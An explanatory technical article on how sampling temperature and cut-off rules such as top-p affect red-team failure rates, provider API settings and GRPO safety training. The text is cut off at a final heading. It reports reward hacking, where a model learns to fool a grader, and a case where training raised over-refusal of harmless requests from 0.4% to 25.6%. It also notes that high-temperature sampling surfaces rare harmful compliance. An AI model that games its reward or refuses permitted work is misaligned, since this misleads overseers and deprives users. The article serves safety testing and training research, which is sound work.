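# Sampling temperature in on-policy training and red teaming

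## What sampling temperature does to a model's outputs

Sampling temperature controls how much chance enters a language model's text. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. The software running the model converts these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Temperature changes how the scores are converted into probabilities. At a low temperature, the draw nearly always picks the top-scoring token, while a higher temperature makes low-scoring tokens come up more often.

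People who train, test or attack these models are often most interested in low-probability tokens. If a model answers a dangerous request safely 399 times in 400, a tester who asks once will very probably see a safe answer, and a developer whose training samples include no unsafe answers has nothing to penalise. How often the unsafe answer appears depends partly on the model and partly on the sampling temperature, which may be set deliberately or left at its default.

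### The formula, and an example to keep

The probability of token *i* at temperature *T* is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where *z_i* is the token's score and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding the same amount to every score cancels out. An equivalent recipe, which *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) uses, is to raise each of the model's original probabilities to the power 1/*T* and rescale. At *T* = 1 the model's own probabilities come through unchanged. As *T* goes to 0, all the probability moves onto the top token, and as *T* grows without limit every token becomes equally likely. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, and it leaves the model's weights alone.

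Suppose a model can either refuse or comply with a harmful request, and the logit for refusal is 6 higher than the logit for compliance. At temperature *T*, the probability that it complies is 1/(1 + exp(6/*T*)).

| Temperature | Chance that one answer complies | Roughly one answer in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0006% | 163,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.019% | 5,300 |
| 1 | 0.25% | 400 |
| 1.5 | 1.8% | 56 |

From the top row to the bottom the failure rate rises almost 3,000-fold, and it is the same model throughout.

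Real refusals are more complicated than a single two-way choice, but maybe less so than one would think. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that the first few tokens usually settle whether a model is refusing, because refusals open in predictable ways. Treating the decision as one step is therefore a tolerable simplification. They also found that at *T* = 2, seven models kept about 92% of the refusals they gave with no randomness.

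The example leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. If we add 50,000 nonsense tokens, each 20 points behind refusal, they hold about 0.01% of the probability between them at *T* = 1. At *T* = 2 they hold 68%, and the model mostly produces gibberish. High temperature therefore brings out both rare failures and nonsense, which is why people seldom use it without a rule for discarding tokens.

### Greedy decoding and cut-off rules

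The simplest such rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token. It is the limit of sampling as *T* goes to 0. Because dividing by zero is undefined, software generally treats a temperature of 0 as a request for greedy decoding. In the refuse-or-comply example, greedy decoding refuses every time.

Even at temperature 0, a model can give different outputs for the same prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes this variation to how providers batch requests, to quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision) and to other nondeterminism on the server. These disturbances are small, so they presumably matter only when two tokens are nearly tied, not when one leads by 6 points.

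Three other rules keep some randomness and discard the tail:

- Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least some fraction of the top token's probability.

After applying any of these rules, the software rescales the remaining tokens' probabilities to sum to one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after finding that unrestricted sampling from GPT-2 drifted into incoherence. They attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are sampled too often. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced min-p specifically for high temperatures.

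Top-p keeps fewer tokens when the model is more confident, while top-k always keeps the same number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with two prompts. After "2 + 2 =", the token "4" has 99% of the probability. Top-p at 0.9 keeps only the "4", while top-k with *k* = 50 also keeps 49 wrong answers. After "I enjoy eating", top-k with *k* = 5 is too narrow, while top-p at 0.9 might keep more than 50 foods.

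A discarded token has a probability of exactly zero at that step, which matters for red teaming because drawing more samples cannot bring it back. Suppose the software applies temperature first and then top-p at 0.95. At *T* = 1, refusal has 99.75% of the probability, which already exceeds 95%, so top-p discards compliance and every sample will be a refusal, even in a million draws. The same holds at *T* = 2, where refusal still has 95.3%. At *T* = 2.1, refusal falls to 94.6%, top-p keeps compliance, and the failure rate jumps from zero to about 5%. Min-p at 0.05 has nearly the same threshold here, just above *T* = 2. Top-k with *k* of 2 or more doesn't remove compliance at any temperature, because temperature doesn't alter ranks.

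(A full vocabulary would blur that jump, and a model can sometimes reach the same bad answer through a different opening token. Order matters too: if the software applies top-p before temperature, no temperature will ever restore the missing token.)

Which tokens top-p and min-p keep depends on the temperature, which is a known problem. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) compares the tokens that survive at *T* = 1 and *T* = 5 for the prompt "The capital of France is". It proposes a rule that keeps only "Paris" at both temperatures, while the established rules it tests let in varying amounts of noise. In practice, then, a temperature doesn't fully specify how a model samples unless the cut-off rule is also given. The term "decoding settings" below covers both.

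### One answer and a thousand answers

Call the chance that a single sampled answer is a failure the one-shot failure rate, *p*. The chance that one answer is fine is 1 − *p*. If *K* answers are independent, the chance that all of them are fine is (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With 1,000 samples of the refuse-or-comply choice and no cut-off, the chance of at least one failure (the at-least-once failure rate) is 0.6% at *T* = 0.5, 17% at *T* = 0.7, 92% at *T* = 1 and nearly 100% at *T* = 1.5. A tester who samples only at *T* = 0.5 would therefore almost certainly miss a failure that would very likely appear in the same number of samples at *T* = 1.

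When *Kp* is small, the formula is approximately *Kp*, but people sometimes use this approximation when *Kp* is a little too large. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and use the approximation to get a probability of 1. The average is one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have two or three and others have none.

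Their experiment shows the gap between one answer and many in real models. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak (wording designed to defeat the safety training). They took one greedy answer per request, then 10,000 samples per request at *T* = 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them over the 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. This is strong evidence that a model can give almost no harmful answers under greedy decoding and still have many rare failures. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of temperature, because the number of samples per request also rose from 1 to 10,000.

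The formula also requires independent samples, so a thousand copies of one cached response count as only one sample. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected repeated judgments from language models that scored other models' answers and found that 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte copies, because the service relaying the requests was storing old responses and resending them.

### The likeliest token and the likeliest answer

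Temperature applies to one token at a time, so lowering it does not necessarily produce the most probable answer as a whole.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer that begins with A has probability 0.06. B has only one continuation, so its complete answer has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks A because it is the more likely first token, and so produces an answer with probability 0.06 and never the B answer, which is more than six times as likely.

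Lowering the temperature makes this worse. Sampling at *T* = 0.5 squares and rescales the first-token probabilities, which lowers B from 40% to 31%. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of *complete* answers would instead raise B to 82%, because the ten A answers would contribute 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and the B answer 0.4² = 0.16.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that sampling at low temperature is not equivalent to sharpening the distribution over whole answers, and describe the belief that it is as a common misconception. Low temperature adds up the probabilities of all of a token's continuations and then raises the total to a power, which favours a token with many moderately likely continuations. Sharpening over whole answers raises each continuation's probability to the power before adding, which favours a token with one very likely continuation. According to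 *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), the difference arises because low temperature rescales probabilities at every position, whereas sharpening rescales them once, over complete answers.

Suppose A starts a refusal that the model can phrase in ten ways, and B starts one stock harmful answer. Greedy decoding produces a refusal, although the most likely complete answer is the harmful one. The numbers are contrived, and real models may rarely look like this. Still, a greedy refusal shows which token was most likely at each step and little else. A tester can't simply look up the most likely answer either because, as Holtzman and colleagues note, finding it is computationally intractable, and approximate searches for it tend to return repetitive text.

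### Training and testing on sampled text

On-policy training means training a model on outputs sampled from its own current version. A rollout is a complete output that the model generates for scoring. *SCOPE-RL* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) describes GRPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm. The model generates a group of answers to each question, a reward function scores them, and the update makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Only answers that appear among the rollouts get a score. In self-play training, copies of a model generate both sides of an exchange, such as an attacker who writes harmful requests and a defender who answers them.

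Red teaming is the search for inputs that make a model behave badly. It often involves up to three models: an attacker that writes prompts, the target being tested, and a grader that scores the target's answers. Each has its own temperature setting, so "the temperature" of a red-teaming study can be ambiguous.

Coverage is the share of a model's possible failures that a set of samples reveals at least once. Expected coverage is the average, over all those failures, of the probability that the samples reveal each one at least once. Temperature affects expected coverage by changing these probabilities. A related quantity, entropy, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. For the two-way choice between refusing and complying, entropy is 0.025 bits at *T* = 1 and 0.13 bits at *T* = 1.5, out of a maximum of 1 bit.

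### A hidden variable

Temperature changes how often a model complies, but people quote compliance rates without it. "The model complies with 0.25% of such requests" is incomplete without a temperature, just as a boiling point is incomplete without a pressure. The omission is most misleading when comparing models. For example, a model whose refusals lead by 6 logits complies 1.8% of the time at *T* = 1.5, while a model whose refusals lead by only 5 logits complies 0.7% of the time at *T* = 1. The second model appears safer, but it would comply more often than the first if both were tested at the same temperature.

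Actual measurements of ability show similar swings. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models on three sets of mathematics problems at temperatures from 0 to 1, and accuracy varied by up to 15% with temperature alone. The papers on the models they surveyed had used temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.7 on the same competition problems, and they found no stated temperature for one model.

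How often papers omit the temperature seems to depend on the field. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, found that 41 of 246 radiology studies mentioned temperature or a related setting (their text also gives the count as 34). *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* found full reporting in 3 of 31. By contrast, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, describe temperature and sampling settings as "reported consistently" across a much larger set of papers in medicine, law, coding and other fields. Papers often omit the sample count *K* as well. Only about a fifth of the papers that Anand audited stated whether the evaluation had been repeated.

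Safety studies often report a temperature of 0. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) tests all 18 of its models this way because earlier work had shown that decoding settings could move safety rates from near zero to over 95%. It argues that temperature 0 separates the model's decision from sampling noise. That is a reasonable choice for ranking models on equal terms, and it takes little compute. It seems wrong to me for finding failures, because in the refuse-or-comply example the "noise" it removes is the failure itself. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) makes the same objection, using a jailbreak prompt whose greedy answer is safe but whose sampled answers include several harmful ones.

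Comparing models at the same temperature is getting harder because some commercial models no longer let users set it. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) used a temperature of 0 where it could and the providers' defaults elsewhere, so a single comparison in the paper mixes settings, some of them unknown.

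## Finding out which decoding settings users will get

A measured failure rate applies to users only if the tester sampled at the settings those users get. Testers used to look up the default settings and guess how far users strayed from them. During 2026, Google and Anthropic stopped letting customers choose these settings on their newest models. OpenAI had already removed that choice for most of its reasoning models.

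Most outside testers reach these models through an API (application programming interface). They send a prompt and optional parameters, such as temperature, and the provider's server returns text. If the server doesn't allow the requested temperature, it can reject the request, usually with a 400 error, or ignore the value and answer anyway. Ignoring the value is riskier for testers because the response doesn't show that the setting had no effect.

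### The rules in late 2026

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving temperature at its default of 1.0, for which Google had optimised the models' reasoning. It warned that lower values could cause looping or worse results, particularly on complex mathematics. For Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google's API ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k that users set, and it will return a 400 error for these settings on future model generations. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page lists a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64 for the model, which was released on 21 July 2026.

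Anthropic went straight to returning errors. On Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns a 400 error, according to Anthropic's migration guide. The *Claude Platform release notes* entry announcing Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 mentions only "API breaking changes", without naming temperature. The rule was extended to the Sonnet line with Sonnet 5 on 30 June and to Haiku, the line for high-volume work, on 7 October, when Anthropic warned that code written for Haiku 4.5 could break on Haiku 5.5. In its *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to omit all three parameters and steer the model by prompting.

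Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for Ruby programmers, gives the most exact version of the rule. For models released after Opus 4.6, the API accepts a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.99 or more, so that old code that sends those values keeps working. It rejects any other temperature or top-p, and any top-k. The page also lists 1.0 as the default temperature, so these models presumably run at 1.0.

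OpenAI's rule depends on reasoning effort, a setting for how much working a model does before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers should remove the temperature and top-p settings unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so nobody outside OpenAI can set their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but if a tester turns reasoning off to set the temperature, the model may refuse differently from the one most users get. The guide doesn't give the temperature used when reasoning is on.

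Users in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, worked out that GPT-5.2 accepted a temperature because its effort defaulted to "none". OpenAI's *Changelog* for 24 April 2026 lists GPT-5.5's default as "medium". A program that sends a temperature and leaves the effort unset can therefore work on one model and fail on a later one, even though neither the program nor the rule about temperature has changed.

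### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model at any temperature, and the developer can only recommend a value. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, also sells access through its own API. Its *Model Parameter Reference* lists default temperatures of 0.0 for the moonshot-v1 series, 0.6 for Kimi K2 and 1.0 for Kimi K2-thinking. In the refuse-or-comply example from the previous section, where refusal leads by 6 logits, the model would never comply at 0.0, but would comply about once in 22,000 answers at 0.6 and about once in 400 at 1.0.

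Moonshot AI fixes the decoding settings for Kimi K2.6 on its own API. Its table of settings lists top-p as 0.95 but gives only "Cannot be modified" for temperature. Other companies hosting the same weights can choose any temperature, so Kimi K2.6 has no single deployed temperature.

The program that runs the weights has its own defaults. In 2025, llama.cpp used a temperature of 0.8 if the operator didn't set one, while vLLM used 1.0 unless the model's files contained a different value. Defaults change between versions, so the installed version is the one to check. Hosts may also quantize the weights, which, together with temperature, can change the model's refusals.

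| Model | What happens to a custom temperature | Published values |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google's API ignores it | T = 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later | Anthropic's API returns an error | Default T = 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unsupported | None in OpenAI's guide |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Unsupported unless reasoning is off | None in OpenAI's guide |
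| Kimi K2.6 on Moonshot AI's API | Unsupported | Top-p 0.95, no temperature |
| Kimi K2 on Moonshot AI's API | Takes effect | Default T = 0.6, top-p 1.0 |
| Any open-weight model on one's own machine | Takes effect | Depends on the operator |

### Why the top-p default matters too

Top-p should be recorded along with temperature, because it can matter more for a rare failure. In the refuse-or-comply example, a top-p of 0.95 rules out compliance when its probability is below about 5%. The threshold is 1% at a top-p of 0.99 and 0.1% at 0.999.

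In 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, Anthropic lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models, to improve answers and reduce errors in tool use. At *T* = 1, compliance has a probability of 0.25%, which is between the old cutoff of 0.1% and the new one of 1%. The change would therefore reduce the model's failure rate from one in 400 to zero, with the same weights and temperature.

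Top-p removes improbable tokens, but an improbable answer can be made entirely of fairly probable ones. Four consecutive tokens with a 10% probability each can all survive a top-p of 0.95, and together they produce an answer that appears once in 10,000 samples. A fixed top-p of 0.95 therefore rules out some rare failures but not others, and a tester who samples the same model with no cut-off will find some failures that users with that setting can't reach.

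### Settings that change on the way

Requests often pass through other companies' software before they reach the model. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many providers' models through one API, silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7. A request that sets them succeeds, but Anthropic's own API would return an error. OpenRouter does the same for Claude Sonnet 5.

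Suppose a researcher uses OpenRouter to test Opus 4.7 at temperatures of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. All five sets of answers come from the same setting. The researcher finds only chance differences between them and may well publish that the model's refusals are robust to temperature. Testing Gemini 3.6 Flash on Google's own API would give the same false result.

Software can also add a temperature that the user never chose. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, the makers of the code editor Cursor confirmed that it was still sending a temperature to Opus 4.7 on Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service. Users noticed only because the new model rejected it. On older models that accept the parameter, the editor's value would presumably have taken effect unnoticed.

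Reasoning effort can also change. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its own effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models. It now passes the setting on to Anthropic, so the same request can produce a different amount of reasoning than before. The default can also differ between models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that doesn't specify effort runs at "medium", whereas on Opus 5 it ran at "high". Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level, so using the same effort setting on both models doesn't make their reasoning conditions equivalent.

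The model or its serving software can also change. OpenAI's `chat-latest` points to a model currently used in ChatGPT, and the changelog lists four new versions under that name between May and August 2026. In February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing its serving software but not its weights. Such a change may not affect refusals, but it can alter the small numerical errors that decide which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

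### Why temperature 0 doesn't give the same answer every time

Where a provider still allows it, testers often set the temperature to 0, hoping for repeatable answers. Anthropic notes in its migration guide that this never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models. Outputs can differ at temperature 0 mostly because of rounding.

Computers store numbers to limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Each of a model's logits depends on a huge number of additions. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which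 the chips add the numbers. The last digits of a logit can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

Such an error can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the text may then diverge. This is more likely to happen in longer answers. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being changed this way, a 2,000-token answer has an 86% chance of at least one change.

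Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, define background temperature as the effective temperature that the serving system's disturbances produce when the nominal temperature is 0. They estimate it by looking for an equivalent temperature in an ideal reference system. Roughly, if a real service set to 0 varies as much as a noise-free system would at 0.05, its background temperature is 0.05. They ran pilot experiments on models from the major providers.

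It makes sense to treat rounding errors as a temperature because they add noise to the logits. Sampling at temperature *T* is mathematically identical to adding random noise (Gumbel noise), scaled by *T*, to every logit and then taking the highest. Rounding errors don't have exactly that distribution, and two requests in similar batches may get similar errors, so a single temperature can only be a rough summary.

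A rough calculation shows that this randomness helps red teaming very little. At a background temperature of 0.01, a token 0.01 logits behind the top one is sampled 27% of the time, but a token 6 logits behind is almost never sampled, because its probability is about e^−600.

### Matching a published evaluation to the served model

A customer who sees a developer's published refusal rate may want to know whether it applies to the model that answers their requests. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, checked whether the public documentation of 13 providers would let the customer find out. Seven of the providers develop models and six host them. None passed the full test, which required a versioned record of what the developer evaluated, an identifier in the API for the version being served, and a clear account of when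 a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation or narrows the old claims.

The paper also reports four small experiments on live services, including a comparison of different endpoints for the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 and a 30-day series of repeated tests at temperature 0. Behaviour varied with the endpoint, the language, the type of response and the date. The experiments can't identify the cause, as the paper acknowledges. Decoding settings are one possibility, but so are system prompts, moderation filters and model updates. The 30-day series is also hard to interpret because answers can vary even at temperature 0, and we don't know how much they vary within a single day. I think the audit of documentation is the stronger result, although it covers only what providers make public, and some may keep good records privately.

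*Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers and found that seven publish quantitative safety measurements and six compare safety across versions. The main problem is that customers lack a way to tie those numbers to the system they are using. Some model names help. Anthropic describes `claude-opus-5` as a fixed identifier, whereas Google's auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable model. But a fixed name identifies only the weights, so customers still have to find the decoding settings separately.

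### What fixed settings solve

When a model's temperature is fixed, testers have only one value to test. Customers can't run the model at 1.5 if its developer tested it at 1.0, and if two customers report different refusal rates, temperature can't be the explanation. There is also little reason to test such a model with greedy decoding, since no user can get greedy answers.

Fixing the temperature at 1.0 improves safety less than it seems to, at least for Claude. Anthropic's setting ran only from 0 to 1, so the change removed just the lower values. In the refuse-or-comply example, a cautious company that had been running the model at 0.5 would go from one failure in 163,000 answers to one in 400.

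Testers lose more, because at temperature 1 they need about 1,210 samples for a 95% chance of seeing that failure at least once, compared with about 165 at temperature 1.5. They have also lost two other shortcuts. Google and Anthropic no longer let developers write the opening words of their newest models' answers, which was an easy way to see what follows when a model doesn't start with a refusal. According to OpenAI's guide, developers should remove requests for token probabilities when reasoning is on. Those probabilities could have revealed an unlikely token without testers having to sample it. Attackers presumably valued the same tools, so there may be good reasons to withhold them from the public, but there is less reason to withhold them from vetted outside testers.

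A provider that sets a fixed temperature may not disclose it, as with Kimi K2.6, or may change it without notice. A tester can then sample the service and measure what users get that week, but can't say which temperature produced the result.

### Recording the deployed settings

1. Write down the whole route from user to model: the app, any routing service, the host and the exact model identifier. Prefer a fixed identifier to one that updates automatically.
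2. Look up temperature, top-p, top-k, min-p and reasoning effort at each stage, and save a dated copy of the documentation. Where a value is unpublished, write "undisclosed" instead of assuming 1.0.
3. For an open-weight model, also record the version of the weights, their numerical precision, the serving program and its version, and the configuration it started with.
4. Check that the temperature setting does something. Ask for a random number between 1 and 1,000 fifty times at *T* = 0 and fifty times at *T* = 1. If the answers are equally varied, some stage is probably dropping the parameter. If all of them are identical at both settings, suspect stored responses.
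5. Save the raw requests and replies, including any version identifier that comes back.
6. Run a small fixed set of prompts several times on the first day of testing and again on the last. A difference between the two days suggests a silent change only if it is clearly larger than the differences within each day.
7. Repeat all this for the attacker and the grader, whose defaults may differ from the target's.

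## How rollout temperature decides which failures training can penalise

A developer that fixes the temperature for its customers can still choose any temperature for the rollouts it trains on. That choice largely determines whether a rare failure like the one in the refuse-or-comply example ever appears in those rollouts.

### One update, step by step

1. The current model answers a batch of prompts, with each answer sampled at the rollout temperature.
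2. A reward function scores each answer. In safety training this is often another model, which might give 1 to an acceptable answer and 0 to a failure.
3. The training software compares each score with a baseline, roughly the score the model could be expected to get. The difference is the answer's advantage.
4. The software changes the weights slightly, so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely. A larger advantage produces a larger change.

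Penalising an answer lowers the probability of its tokens in the contexts where they occurred. The update has no term for answers that the model didn't sample. The updated model then answers the next batch. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) calls this kind of learning local improvement, because the reward changes behaviour in the situations that the current model reaches.

In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the baseline is the group's average score. With *G* answers scoring *r*₁ to *r_G*, the advantage of answer *i*, as Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026) give it in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, is

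$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Take a group of 16 answers with one failure. The mean score is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the failure has an advantage of −3.87 and each acceptable answer has +0.26. With two failures in the group, each gets −2.65. A lone failure therefore draws an especially heavy penalty. (Some versions of GRPO skip the division, which leaves −0.94 for the lone failure and +0.06 for the rest.)

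If all 16 answers are acceptable, every score equals the mean, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. The same happens if all 16 are failures, so neither group provides any direct signal about the failure.

Groups in which every answer fails are common in practice. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts, with eight answers per group, and in half of the groups every answer was unsafe. Such groups have zero advantage but can still change the model, because GRPO is often run with an extra term that rewards varied output. Chen and colleagues prove that when every reachable answer is equally unsafe, this term spreads the model's probability more evenly over the unsafe answers. On their hardest prompts, unsafe answers stayed frequent and became more diverse during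 training.

One remedy includes supervised training on a safe reference answer, which works even if the model never samples a safe answer. In one comparison, adding this training raised the share of safe rollouts on harmful prompts from 24% to 50%.

### Counting the groups that carry a signal

Let *p* again be the one-shot failure rate, with independent answers. All *G* answers are acceptable with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*, and all of them fail with probability *p*^*G*. In every other case the group is mixed, so the chance of a mixed group is

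$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

Chen and colleagues state the same formula as a theorem. Here it is for the refuse-or-comply example, with 10,000 prompts and 16 answers to each:

| Rollout temperature | Chance that one answer complies | Groups with a signal, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0006% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.019% | 30 |
| 1 | 0.25% | 390 |
| 1.5 | 1.8% | 2,500 |

Every row uses 160,000 answers. At *T* = 0.5, the developer gets one useful group from them. Sampling more can make up the difference, but to match the 390 useful groups at *T* = 1, the developer would need to sample about 13 times as many groups at *T* = 0.7 and nearly 400 times as many at *T* = 0.5.

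For a rare failure, *p*^*G*, the chance that every sample in a group fails, is negligible. It matters when the model nearly always fails on a prompt, since a failure rate of 399 in 400 gives as few mixed groups as a rate of 1 in 400. Methods that take their baseline from outside the group, such as from a second model that predicts the score, can still penalise a group in which every sample fails, but they too need the failure to be sampled.

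Several things make the real count lower than the table suggests, including the top-p cut-off. With top-p at 0.95, the software excludes compliance from sampling at *T* = 1, so the 390 groups fall to zero. Chen and colleagues set top-p to 1.0 for their rollouts, which keeps every token.

Failures also cluster on certain prompts, whereas the table uses the same failure rate for every prompt. If about 250 of the prompts fail 10% of the time and the others never fail, the average rate at *T* = 1 is still one in 400, but only about 200 groups are mixed, because many failures occur in groups that already have one.

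The signal also shrinks as training succeeds. If training widens the lead of refusal from 6 logits to 8, the count at *T* = 1 falls from 390 to about 53. At a lead of 10, it is about 7, though it would still be about 200 at *T* = 1.5. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect for correct solutions that a model gradually stops using. As a solution becomes rare, both its chance of appearing in a group and its expected contribution to the update go to zero. The same reasoning applies to failures, so on-policy training at a fixed temperature tends to make a failure rare without eliminating it. Training also usually makes a model's outputs less varied, which is a reason to reconsider the temperature during a run.

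### Failures that nobody sampled can still change

An update made on one prompt can change the model's answers to many others, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. The count leaves this out and treats each prompt as if it were learned separately.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed, and the model does better to switch to another tool after the key has failed a couple of times. They made this switch rare in the training text and then ran GRPO, sampling at *T* = 1. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine rules tested, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some of them. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules, but its probability of switching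 on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points, evidently because it had learned a general habit from the other rules.

Training can correct a failure that was never sampled. For example, penalising compliance with requests about explosives may well also reduce compliance with requests about poisons.

Training needs some successes to generalise from, though. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four training methods on a path-finding task that the starting model never solved. None received any reward, and all ended with zero success, even though two ran for about five times as long as the others. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would learn by estimating, before training, how many groups would contain a successful switch. A run with about 35 such groups had a 50% chance of learning, compared with 10% for 10 groups and 90% for 80.

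Those thresholds can't be applied to the table, so 30 groups at *T* = 0.7 don't necessarily give a developer nearly even odds of removing a failure. According to the paper, the threshold is specific to its puzzles and recipe. Rewarding a rare success makes it more frequent, so more groups contain it and learning speeds up, whereas penalising a rare failure makes it rarer and slows learning. The number of groups needed to teach a model to stop doing something may therefore be quite different, and can't be inferred from these experiments.

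Generalisation can also go further than a developer wants. One of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, initially refused 0.4% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. After plain GRPO training, it refused 25.6%.

Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with GRPO on feedback from simulated users. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they preferred short-sighted advice, such as encouragement to drink. The researchers measured how much more harmful the models' answers were to gameable users than to everyone else. In the life-coach setting, three of the Qwen models started with no gap. One of them, with 4 billion parameters, showed none for the first half of training and then developed a larger gap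 than two smaller models did.

Eshuijs and colleagues nevertheless argue that on-policy training gives a "safety buffer", because a model that rarely produces harmful answers gives the reward few chances to reinforce them. They have decent evidence that the buffer comes from safety training, since two models without such training became much more harmful than safety-trained models of the same size. If the buffer does depend on harmful answers being rare, a higher rollout temperature should weaken it by making unlikely answers more frequent. They ran everything at *T* = 1, so their results can't show whether it does.

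### The reward has to recognise the failure

Training can't penalise a sampled failure if the reward function gives it full reward. *RLVP* (2026) compares training on task outcomes alone with training that also penalises forbidden steps. Outcome-only training produced models that solved the task but often broke the rules in the process. More exploration wouldn't have fixed this, because a solution that broke the rules scored as well as one that followed them.

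Worse, when the reward function scores a failure as a success, training reinforces the failure. This is reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing what the developer intended. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict before training which weaknesses of a judge model a policy will exploit, based on how often the policy already produces a given kind of wrong answer and how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

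Temperature acts on the first ingredient. Suppose that, in the running example, the model complied in a way that fooled the grader, and that acceptable answers scored slightly lower. At *T* = 0.5, the trick would be rewarded in about one group in 10,000, and the model might never learn it. At *T* = 1.5, it would be rewarded in about 2,500 in 10,000. Here the feedback runs the other way, as in the puzzle experiments, because each reinforced success makes the next one more likely. Sampling at a higher temperature therefore helps remove the failures that the reward function catches, but it also helps entrench the ones that it misses. Before raising the temperature, a developer would do well to run the reward function on a few hundred samples generated at the higher temperature and read the ones that score best.

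### How much of the batch is still readable

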